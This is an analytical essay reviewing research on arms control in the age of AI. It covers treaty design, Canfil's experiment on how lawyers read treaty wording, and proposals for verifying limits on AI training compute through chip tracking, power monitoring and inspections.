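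The description of AI is convincing, but the dataset does not support the stronger claim. Biological weapons were in the dead zone too, and governments still signed the Biological Weapons Convention, though without verification. The dataset also contains no technology quite like AI. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that they left out components and "enabling" technologies, such as semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers. Including these would have made the theory look stronger than it is, because most would have fallen in the dead zone and states had little to gain from limiting them anyway. By 2025 they were describing AI as an enabling technology. If that is right, their prediction about AI extends the theory to a class of technology they had excluded from the dataset.

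Their argument about AI's effect on other weapons may matter more. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because intelligence services could recognise a warship. An AI-guided warship needs no crew quarters, so a cargo vessel with hidden missile launchers could fill some of the same roles. With AI, converting civilian equipment to military use could also take hours instead of months. Sixteen of the 29 episodes involve widely used weapons that outsiders could recognise. If AI removed the visible differences between these weapons and civilian equipment, many of them would move into the dead zone as well.

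Vaynman and Volpe think governments could prevent this by keeping military systems visibly different from civilian ones, and they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set the standards. Their main precedent, the separation of missiles from space rockets, is only partly encouraging, because governments put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, not to help the other side count them.

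### Limiting weapons before they exist

Governments could avoid some of these problems by banning a weapon before anyone has it. They seldom do, and Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, argues that secrecy is part of the reason, along with poor foresight. A state that leads in a new technology keeps its work secret so that others cannot copy it. Its rivals do the same, so the leader cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the weapon is usually emerging or already in service, and the leader is in a race it cannot win.

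Suppose that, compared with a ban, having a weapon alone is worth 3 points a year to the leader, that each side loses 2 points a year once both have it, and that neither will then give it up. Over ten years, a six-year lead is worth 10 points, so the leader refuses a ban. A three-year lead is worth −5, so it should accept one. A leader that expects six years but gets three will refuse a ban and end up worse off than if it had accepted.

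Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect their lead to be short. The paper's May 2026 revision supports this with data on such agreements since 1850 and with the little-known cases of weather weapons and systems for launching missiles from the deep sea.

Treaties eventually covered both kinds of weapon. According to Project Ploughshares (2022), the Environmental Modification Convention of the 1970s bars "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that change the Earth or outer space to injure another member. The ban was only partly anticipatory, because American aircraft had already seeded clouds over Indochina to turn supply routes to mud. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 prohibits fixing nuclear weapons or their launchers to the ocean floor, and has one of the weakest verification scores in the Uppsala sample. States may have accepted weak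 verification because submarines were already a better way to deploy nuclear weapons underwater.

An earlier version of the argument, in the Belfer Center's summary of a talk by Canfil, explained restraint differently. *Controlling Tomorrow* describes leaders who depend on rival groups of advisers, some who want to speed up research and others who want to slow it down. Leaders who are pessimistic about the future accept a ban as a hedge. Canfil drew on four Cold War cases and records from seven archives, and found that such bans were far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested, and that they could happen without trust, verifiability or a clear line between military and civilian uses. This contradicts the strongest form of the dead-zone argument. But a count of early bans may be misleading if many covered weapons that nobody badly wanted.

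Collections of signed treaties, like histories of famous disputes, miss the treaties that a new weapon prevented. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps partly corrects for this by listing all agreements that governments have proposed since 1945, signed or not. Even that list omits ideas that officials abandoned before proposing them.

### If surprises keep coming

None of these collections covers a period in which AI was greatly speeding up science. The Uppsala collection ends in 2021, and the set of treaty texts that Vaynman and Volpe used to check their list of technologies ends in 2010. Each theory's predictions about continuous surprise are therefore extrapolations.

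If Tefera and colleagues are right, surprises matter mainly through their effect on relations between governments. Surprises could even help arms control, because states that fear a hidden breakthrough have more reason to want inspectors, but the inspectors would need to know what to look for. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied 99 verification methods in 33 treaties. They think the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, but expect procedures for AI to need continuous revision because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

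In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, whether a technology is becoming easier or harder to control matters more than how fast it changes. Satellites were easy to control for about 13 years. If they had developed ten times faster, that opportunity would have lasted about 16 months, less than the 22 months New START took. But rockets became easier to control, so faster change would have brought the opportunity to control them sooner. Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) describes newer technologies as promising because diplomats have not yet hardened their positions on them.

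Canfil's theory predicts that if rivals can catch up quickly, leads will be short and early limits should become more attractive. A three-year lead shrinks to about four months if the follower's research speeds up tenfold and the leader's does not. But if AI mostly helps the country that is already ahead, leads will grow and the leader will prefer to delay limits. Secrecy makes it hard to know which is happening. Private companies complicate matters further. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

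The two theories differ most on AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect the gap between the United States and China to stay small, and most breakthroughs to become public because companies make them. On Canfil's account, these conditions favor agreeing on limits early. Vaynman and Volpe still think such limits would fail, because nobody could verify them. Governments have accepted bans they could not properly verify, such as the one on weather weapons, but those weapons were easy to give up. Neither Washington nor Beijing thinks it could easily do without advanced AI.

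## An experiment with lawyers: does a new technology escape an old treaty?

*Convergent Flexibility* tests whether the wording of an old rule determines if it covers a technology its drafters did not foresee. Real treaties differ in too many ways for their histories to show the effect of wording alone, so Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, invented one. He wrote it in two versions and asked 450 people with legal training whether it covered a new satellite. This experiment is the paper's main evidence.

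### Does law always lag behind technology?

A common view is that a treaty's wording makes little difference, because nobody can regulate what they cannot foresee and so law always lags behind technology. Lawyers call this lag the pacing problem. President Kennedy complained in 1963 that each major invention forced politicians to invent a new institution. Others take the opposite view almost as strongly. Viveros Álvarez (2026), in *Piercing the Veil*, describes as a basic premise that all international law applies to AI because the law is "technology neutral".

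Canfil objects that if law could never keep up with technology, every important new weapon would disrupt treaties, and many do not. Lasers caused a long dispute under the ABM Treaty, but no government contested the legality of stealth technology, although the United States had a monopoly on it for decades. However, governments may have stayed silent about stealth only because no treaty prohibited hiding from radar. The agreements that Canfil collected in *Controlling Tomorrow* are better evidence, because they limited weapons before anyone had them.

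In the case studies in *System Shocks*, inventors sometimes give up a breakthrough, or hide it, rather than use it to challenge a rule. Canfil treats both as signs that law has some force. Giving up a weapon is clearly a success for the treaty, but a weapon may be just as dangerous when hidden.

International law does favour the inventor in one respect. Under a principle from the 1927 *Lotus* court ruling, states may do whatever no rule forbids. A government with a new weapon therefore only has to show that existing bans do not cover it.

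### Vague words and general words

Political scientists have usually treated all imprecise wording as making evasion easier. Canfil distinguishes vague words, which have unclear boundaries, like "high" or "low", from general words, which cover a broad category, like "vehicle".

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart popularised the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose that in 1885 a town had banned "horse-drawn carriages" instead. The ban would clearly have covered carts and sensibly left out prams, but it would not have covered the first motor cars a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have, because a car is a kind of vehicle. If the town had banned anything "too fast", drivers and their opponents could each have argued for the reading that suited them.

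Canfil predicts that vague wording will divide governments in this way, while general wording will push them all towards the stricter reading. The distinction is useful, but real words are often both vague and general. Hart used the park rule to show that even a plain general word leaves some cases unclear, such as whether roller skates are vehicles.

### The satellite treaty

The scenario is set in 2039. Ten years earlier, every state ratified an Orbital Convention that lets each country have up to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. "Permitted" satellites do not count towards the limit. One country has reached its limit and has invented a satellite called XNS. If XNS is restricted, deploying it would break the treaty.

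Canfil randomly gave each participant one of eight versions of the case. In four, XNS differed only slightly from earlier satellites, and in the other four it followed an orbit that never quite repeated, shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. Spacecraft have used such orbits, but few people outside the field know of them, and Canfil left out the technical name so that participants could not look it up.

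The experiment also varied the wording of four clauses that defined a restricted satellite. For example, the precise version referred to a "planetary barycenter", the centre of mass that a satellite orbits, while the imprecise version referred to a "gravitational centerpoint", a broader category that includes barycenters. Two of the imprecise clauses were general and two were vague. Canfil mixed them deliberately, reasoning that if lawyers still favoured the strict reading, generality must have outweighed vagueness. But no version contained only general clauses or only vague ones, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of either alone.

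Finally, the task in half of the versions was to write an impartial opinion for the office that registers satellites. In the rest, it was to advise the government that had invented XNS and called it a top national priority.

Participants decided whether XNS was restricted, said how confident they were, and wrote a legal brief. They were competing for about $25,000 in prizes, which depended partly on how persuasive the brief was. The instructions suggested half an hour, but the median participant spent more than two hours and wrote over 600 words. (The article's total of 10,000 hours would mean 22 hours each, so some people probably left the page open.)

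### What the lawyers decided

Canfil combined each verdict with the participant's confidence in a score from −3, for certainly permitted, to +3, for certainly restricted. Canfil, in *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*, gives regression results that imply these averages:

| Wording | Satellite | Impartial adviser | Government's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Familiar | 2.06 | 2.08 |
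| Precise | Novel | −2.04 | −2.30 |
| General and vague | Familiar | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| General and vague | Novel | 1.07 | 0.94 |

The lawyers were confident that the precise wording restricted the familiar satellite and almost as confident that it did not restrict the novel one. They leaned towards reading the looser wording as restricting both.

The article reports −4.837 when describing how lawyers applied the precise text to the novel satellite. This cannot be an average score, because the lowest possible score is −3. The supplementary tables show that it is an interaction term, which measures how much the effect of novelty depended on the wording. In the simplest model, novelty lowered the score by 4.2 points under the precise wording and raised it by 0.6 under the looser wording, a difference of about −4.8. Adjusting for participants' characteristics changes this difference only slightly.

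The precise wording failed partly because of how the experiment was designed. A careful reader will probably conclude that a rule that refers to a planet's centre of mass does not apply to a satellite that orbits something else. The result for the looser wording is more informative, because lawyers could have called the new orbit unprecedented and allowed the satellite, but on average they did not.

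Their agreement was limited, though. An average near 1 on this scale is only a mild leaning, and the answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points under the looser wording and, the published figures imply, about 1.4 under the precise wording. Given these figures, at least about one in six lawyers who read the looser text must have classed XNS as permitted. "Convergence" in this trial therefore means that the two groups of advisers had similar averages. Individual lawyers agreed with each other more when the text was precise, even when it led them to approve the novel satellite.

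Looser wording also made lawyers less sure about the familiar satellite. For impartial advisers, the precise wording has a higher average score if fewer than about 30 percent of new satellites are novel in this way, and the looser wording has a higher one above that. The exact threshold means little, because a confidence score does not measure how much a mistake would matter. But the frequency of surprise clearly matters to the choice. A treaty drafter who expects steady improvements to known weapons has good reason to be precise, while one who expects many real novelties should prefer broad categories.

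Working for the interested government lowered the average score by 0.272 points, but the change was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to +0.08, so the trial rules out a large average effect but not a moderate one. The biggest gap, 0.62 points, was over the familiar satellite under the looser wording, where the government's advisers were almost evenly balanced between the two readings. This gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and could be due to chance, but one would expect vague clauses to help a client in this case.

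### How the reasons changed

The client affected the advisers' reasons more than their verdicts. Canfil used a statistical method to sort the words in the briefs into recurring themes and compare how common each theme was in different versions of the case. Among advisers who wanted to restrict XNS, the impartial ones relied more on the plain meaning of the treaty, while the government's advisers wrote more about credibility and legitimacy. The largest significant shift was about 20 percentage points.

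One adviser warned that "Other countries will still likely view XNS as restricted" and recommended that the government stop investing in it. Canfil concludes that the text first shapes which arguments lawyers find plausible, and that lawyers who serve an ambitious client then explain the harm an implausible argument would do. Concern for reputation could also favor leniency. One impartial adviser who had read the precise text wrote that restricting a satellite that met none of the criteria would damage the registration office's credibility.

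This evidence is less reliable than the verdicts. Several of the government's advisers wrote almost the same phrase about jeopardising "our national credibility", which suggests that the idea may have come from their instructions. The comparison also leaves out everyone who thought XNS was permitted, so random assignment no longer fully protects it from bias. That bias is probably small, because the verdicts were nearly the same whichever client the advisers had.

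### Who took part

The participants came from 62 countries, but nearly all had joined through national security law societies at five American law schools. Canfil recruited the other 48 for a pilot through online forums for lawyers and law students. The participants' median age was 25, 60 percent were still enrolled, and 69 percent were US citizens. The article describes 41 percent as having practice experience, but this group includes third-year students.

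Canfil found no meaningful differences by nationality, experience or legal tradition, and argues that the results should apply widely because lawyers around the world learn similar methods. This is plausible for how lawyers carefully read a text, but less certain for how a government lawyer in Moscow or Beijing would weigh that text against official policy. Only about 6 percent of participants, fewer than 30 people, were Chinese citizens, and they were spread across eight versions, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference between them and the others.

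The main result is otherwise statistically solid. Canfil registered the plan before collecting the data, exceeded the target of 400 participants, and found nearly the same interaction in each round from 2020 to 2025. Nobody seems to have published a reply or repeated the trial since the article appeared in March 2026. A useful replication would recruit serving legal advisers and separate the general clauses from the vague ones.

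### From an essay contest to a foreign ministry

Canfil argues that the prize money gave advisers a reason to please their client, so their restraint shows how reluctant they were to stretch the law. But the contest named a senior law professor as a judge, and the criteria included clarity and logical consistency as well as persuasiveness, so an honest reading of the treaty may have been the best way to win. The outcome also had no consequences for anyone's career or country.

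Real governments have sometimes adopted the more convenient reading, as the Reagan administration did with its broad interpretation of the ABM Treaty. Canfil's historical cases, tear gas and novichok, also give the theory weaker support than the trial does.

Legal advice can restrain a leader only if lawyers are free to give it and the leader listens. Canfil accepts that some governments ask lawyers only to justify decisions already made. An order that President Trump signed after returning to office forbids US government lawyers from contradicting the president or the attorney general on matters of law. Canfil expects such pressure to drive good lawyers out of government rather than change how they read treaties. If so, the psychological finding could be right but have little influence on policy.

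The invented treaty also had no right of withdrawal, which kept participants focused on what the text meant but removed an important choice. An adviser to a real government could say that the treaty covers the new weapon and that the government should therefore leave, roughly as happened with the ABM Treaty in 2001. No one in the trial advised a rival government that wanted XNS banned, so the trial did not test whether two hostile states would agree.

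The experiment also included only one surprise. General wording helps when surprises come quickly, because a government can apply it as soon as a new weapon appears instead of waiting years for an amendment. But every new weapon needs its own judgement. If general wording had a 90 percent chance of producing an agreed answer each time, and the judgements were independent, the chance of agreeing on five weapons in a row would be 59 percent. In practice the judgements would not be independent, since one lenient decision could become a precedent for the next. XNS was also only one step beyond earlier satellites, and a weapon that differed from its predecessors in several ways might be harder to classify by analogy.

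### The kind of failure that wording can prevent

The trial gives good evidence that narrow technical definitions can cause scope failure and some evidence that broader categories can prevent it. Better wording would help most when the gap is accidental, but it would not have closed the deliberate gap in SALT I.

Participants received an intelligence report that described exactly how XNS moved, so the experiment did not test verification failure. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile, by contrast, was about how far it could fly. Many of the agreements in the collection from Uppsala University (2026) have no procedure for settling factual disputes of this kind.

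General wording could even make a bargain failure more likely. If a broad clause forces a state to give up a valuable new weapon, the state may decide the treaty is no longer worth keeping. Canfil adds that states confident of a lasting lead may prefer rules that don't cover new technology, because their rivals must then bargain for any new limit.

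## Verification: what AI reveals and what it hides

A treaty needs some way for each side to find out what the other has built. This was fairly easy for missiles, because they are large enough for satellites and inspectors to check against each side's declared numbers. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START authorised national technical means and forbade interference with them.

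Inspectors could sometimes use physical measurements to distinguish weapons that looked alike. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent because researchers cannot yet look inside a model and produce evidence about its behaviour that all experts would accept.

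### Discovery with little outward sign

Weapons research used to need many scientists, and rivals could notice when those scientists moved or stopped publishing. Pruet and colleagues think this dependence on people made governments somewhat transparent to each other, which helped stability. But an advance made in a small data centre might be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside".

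The owner of a secret might not notice its loss either. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as a cabinet's discussion of war plans, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world that anyone clever enough can rediscover. A rival's AI could therefore work out how a weapon functions without a stolen blueprint or a spy, and counter-intelligence officers would have no theft to detect.

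Important discoveries in AI research itself may need little equipment. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to a study Scher cites. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some ideas work only at large scale, though, and testing them takes enough computing power to be easier to detect. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance leading AI systems, few enough for intelligence services to watch. Watching them would help much less once AI did most of the research, because people can copy an AI system and run it out of sight.

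A state that hides a discovery may still be unable to hide the weapon built from it, because satellites and spies can look for the factories and outdoor tests that new hardware requires. *Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements* (Spedding, 2024), which mapped 22 technologies and drew on interviews with experts, concluded that progress in materials, computing and manufacturing would come in small steps that governments could monitor, with few strategic surprises. The interviews took place before AI's cryptographic results of 2026. The conclusion still seems reasonable for physical weapons, but it is much less reassuring about codebreaking and other advances in software.

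Inspectors could monitor the computers that produce an idea, because they cannot look for the idea directly. Governments would then have to agree on how much uncertainty they could accept.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements, rather than seismological ones, about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate and how much spying the visits would allow. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and wording. The Limited Test Ban Treaty they signed later that year did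 not ban underground tests.

A made-up example shows why scientists could not settle the choice between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that 100 seismic events a year looked suspicious, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 14 percent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 31 percent chance. Over five years of cheating, the chances would rise to 54 and 84 percent. Whether either number is good enough depends on how much harm the tests would do before anyone caught them, and on how much a cheating state would fear exposure.

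Opponents of a ban could also exploit real technical doubts. A country can muffle the seismic signal of an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the method's usefulness depends on the geology, the difficulty of the construction and the other traces it would leave. Opponents stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, and supporters the practical difficulties.

Joint research can narrow such disputes. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley thinks the group is a useful precedent but that its pace would be far too slow for AI.

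### A treaty on large training runs

Daley applies these lessons to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Developers create an AI model in a training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for months. The agreement would require each country to declare in advance any run that used more than a set amount of computation on specified chips, and would ban runs of that size that were undeclared or unmonitored. Both countries could still train models as powerful as they liked, but each would have warning of the other's large runs, so neither would have to prepare for the worst.

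National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare limited reports from these organizations with chip inventories and other evidence. If something did not match, the secretariat could request controlled access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

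To check that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. A rival could use the same facts to learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks were, which sites did secret work and how a leading laboratory trained its models. AI worsens this trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman described, because better analysis extracts more from the same data. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A cautious government would also have to consider what its rival might learn by applying future AI to stored data.

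In Daley's account, solving one problem can worsen another. When the inspected side fears spying, it releases less data. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying.

Daley argues convincingly for the direction of each effect but does not estimate its size. If each new round of demands is smaller than the last, the two sides can still reach a settlement, as they did over START's inspections. Daley also assumes that both countries want warning. A leading country that expected a small head start to bring a lasting monopoly would have little reason to give any warning.

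Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring system to separate proof of compliance from all other information and to let the inspected side check what left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks, but not across a whole treaty system facing a hostile state. Daley also wants a trusted panel to test possible ways of cheating and publish how likely they are to work, so that opponents could not revive the same technical objection whenever a deal was close. Finally, the checks would have to work during training, because discovering a violation after a country has trained and copied a model gives no warning.

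### Monitoring without inspectors

Machines could replace some inspectors. One advantage is that a government can limit what a machine records. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, points out that a host country can decide where an inspector goes and confiscate their notes, but cannot stop them from looking around or remembering. The two sides can agree on a fixed camera's direction and resolution.

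Scher suggests having an AI search a company's code for banned research and report only violations, so that no foreign inspector sees the rest. Inspectors would need to know that the AI had searched all the code and that nobody had tricked it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Other proposals use chips that sign reports about their own work. The attack on HAWK shows the risk of relying on such chips, since a signature scheme can fail after years of study while the chips that depend on it are still in service. Designers would need a way to replace the scheme without reopening the treaty.

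International inspectorates already use AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), the organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty uses machine learning to help distinguish earthquakes from nuclear explosions. It combines seismic data with underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. National intelligence agencies use pattern recognition to look for illicit purchases in trade and financial records. Allison and Herzog give no error rates for any of these uses. The test-ban organisation aims for about a 90 percent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion, and the IAEA aims for about the same chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear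 material. These targets apply to whole systems and do not show how much AI contributes.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports a research trial of a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres. The classifier found every data centre in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. False alarms matter as much as misses when the search covers a whole country. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a classifier that wrongly flagged only 1 percent of them would produce 59,000 false alarms.

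Vaynman argues that better monitoring makes treaties more likely only under certain conditions. Monitoring helps when a state can do it from outside, as with satellites, because a treaty then exposes nothing new. When monitoring needs the other side's consent, each state must be able to show what it has and has not collected. The technology's effect on concealment also matters, because a state may use it to hide a violation or a legitimate secret.

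By these tests, Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely. AI can search large numbers of satellite images for mobile missiles, but it fails in unpredictable ways and is fairly easy to fool. In one experiment, stickers on a street sign made an AI misidentify it, and a state might similarly disguise a tank as a delivery truck. A monitoring state also cannot easily prove how little its AI will infer from inspection data, because explaining the system would reveal the state's own secrets. Satellite monitoring once depended on secrecy too. In 1979 American officials feared that Moscow had learned how their reconnaissance satellites worked, and members of Congress questioned whether the United States could still monitor SALT II.

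Vaynman's pessimism about AI rests on judgement rather than measurement, and it seems too general. A country can use AI to read pictures from its own satellites without access to the other side's territory, so by Vaynman's reasoning this use should help verification. That pessimism fits inspections inside laboratories and data centres much better, and Daley's agreement would depend on such inspections.

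### An index of hiding and detecting

Allison and Herzog turn the contest between concealment and detection into a simple model of secret nuclear weapons programs. Their Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the difference between two scores:

RAI = P − D

P measures how well technology helps a state hide a program, and D measures how well others can find one. A positive index favours the state hiding the program. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so detection starts with a 30-point advantage.

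P grows smoothly, because companies keep improving AI and other general-purpose tools for commercial reasons. It levels off as it approaches 120, since even perfect designs need uranium and machinery. After t years,

P = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where g is the rate of growth. D rises only in occasional steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. In the basic case, it gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven.

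The index determines the chance of detecting a program:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The chance of detection never falls below 10 percent, because a secret program always risks some exposure. Allison and Herzog estimate that states attempt such a program once every 20 years on average, based on about ten technically advanced states with a 0.5 percent chance each per year. The historical record since 1991 gives a similar figure.

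Suppose g is 0.23, which makes P double about every three years at first. In year five, P is about 46 and D is 55, so the index is −9 and the chance of detection is 97 percent. The two scores are equal after 6.27 years. By year eight, P is 67 and D is 59, so the index is +8 and the chance of detection is only 14 percent. Detection collapses suddenly even though the technology changes gradually. Over the decade, the model gives a 16 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

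Allison and Herzog also test a crash program of three large upgrades, which raises D to 82 by year six and makes detection more sensitive to the index. In another variant, states make up to four times as many attempts once hiding has a large lead.

| Initial doubling time of P | Modest upgrades | Crash program | Modest upgrades, more attempts | Crash program, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
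| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

*Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years*

In the fastest case, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months, and the crash program delays this by only four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection would not be enough in that case, and that governments would have to restrict the technology or give states fewer reasons to want nuclear weapons.

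The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. P can approach 120, while detection stops at 82 even with the crash program, so hiding must eventually overtake it. Allison and Herzog write that in the slowest case the crash program keeps detection ahead indefinitely, but their formula shows hiding overtaking it after 10.3 years, just outside the ten-year window. They also state that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but by their formula it would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts by about 6 percent.

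The model also has no data linking AI progress to concealment. An AI that becomes twice as capable does not necessarily make an enrichment plant twice as hard to find. The results could be very different if AI improved detection as smoothly as it improves concealment. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, not a forecast. Its most useful lesson is that an upgrade achieves little if it arrives when concealment is already far ahead of detection.

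### Can governments count computing power?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task of controlling AI chips into three parts: tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips looks feasible because, as with missiles, few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all advanced processors, and three firms supply the necessary memory. Like missiles, chips could also be listed in a register, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to the accounts of nuclear material that the IAEA checks.

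Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

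| Size of site, in H100s | Power | What an observer sees from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government had concealed it. Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites that exchange updates over the internet.

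Electricity use could reveal even small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, a power company compared readings from about 9,000 devices to locate illegal cannabis farms that were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. A cheat could hide a small cluster inside a business that already uses much more power, but Parshall estimates that only about 235,000 American sites are large enough. Inspectors could visit some of them at random.

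| Computation in the secret run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding one within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10^26 operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^25 operations | 13 | 24,112 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. The figures are based on the assumptions that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips and that data from the power grid is trustworthy. The second assumption is reasonable if the cheat is a private company, but less so in a treaty between rivals, where the suspected cheat may be the government that controls the meters.

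Parshall calls the detection goal "largely a political decision", much as it was in 1963. It depends on what the cheat stands to gain and lose. If a rational cheat would gain 19 times as much from success as it would lose by getting caught, only a chance of detection above 95 percent will deter it. Raising the goal from 95 to 99 percent here requires only about 1.4 times as many inspections.

Progress in efficiency is a more serious problem. Unlike a limit of 710 missile launchers, a limit on computation weakens over time, because the same amount of computation produces a better model every year. Parshall uses a current rate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years, and inspectors would need nine times as many visits to find the secret run. If negotiators fixed a threshold on the first day of talks and the treaty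 took effect 22 months later, as New START did, the threshold would by then be about 7.5 times too high.

Governments could lower the threshold on a schedule, but they would have to predict progress correctly. They could also restrict AI research. Parshall uses an estimate that efficiency would then improve only 1.5-fold a year, which would stretch the two years to nearly six. But the stability of the verifiable threshold would then depend on research restrictions that inspectors mostly could not check, because experiments may need only eight chips. Scher considers experiments of that kind effectively undetectable.

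Koopmanschap and Barten compare four draft agreements that would make training illegal above a set amount of computation. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

A model can also solve harder problems if it gets more computing time to reason after training, so a country could gain an important capability without starting a training run that it had to declare. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a treaty limiting capabilities would need certified tests of what models can do, and a shared authority to run them. Such tests would measure capabilities directly, but would bring inspectors much closer to the secrets that each side wants to protect. A warning agreement like Daley's needs less precision, because its threshold only has to identify runs worth knowing about. The parties would still have to keep revising the threshold, or important runs would eventually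 fall below it.

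## Can existing frameworks adapt? The diplomatic record and the proposals

Governments can revise a threshold, or any other part of a treaty, only if they are still negotiating with each other. In 2026 they discussed AI and weapons in several forums but agreed to no binding limits in any of them.

### The non-proliferation conference

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. It also obliges the five members it recognises as nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest review conference ended on 22 May 2026, after four weeks, without an agreed document. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

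The final dispute was about Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the draft mostly reaffirmed promises from 1995, 2000 and 2010, but the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear program, which apparently prevented consensus.

Negotiators had dropped AI from the text before then. Earlier drafts had included language on AI in nuclear command and control, which only Russia opposed, according to InDepthNews (2026). Negotiators also removed safety principles for the Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine and every reference to North Korea's nuclear program. Under a consensus rule, one objection can be enough to remove a subject, whether new or old.

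The failure does not change any state's obligations. The treaty covers any nuclear explosive, however a state designs it, so the ban would still apply to a bomb designed with AI. But the failure does harm the treaty's credibility. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The next conference would normally take place in 2031, by which time AI will probably have changed a great deal.

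### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

No treaty has replaced New START, and President Trump rejected President Putin's offer to keep respecting its main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow saw no point in making further offers.

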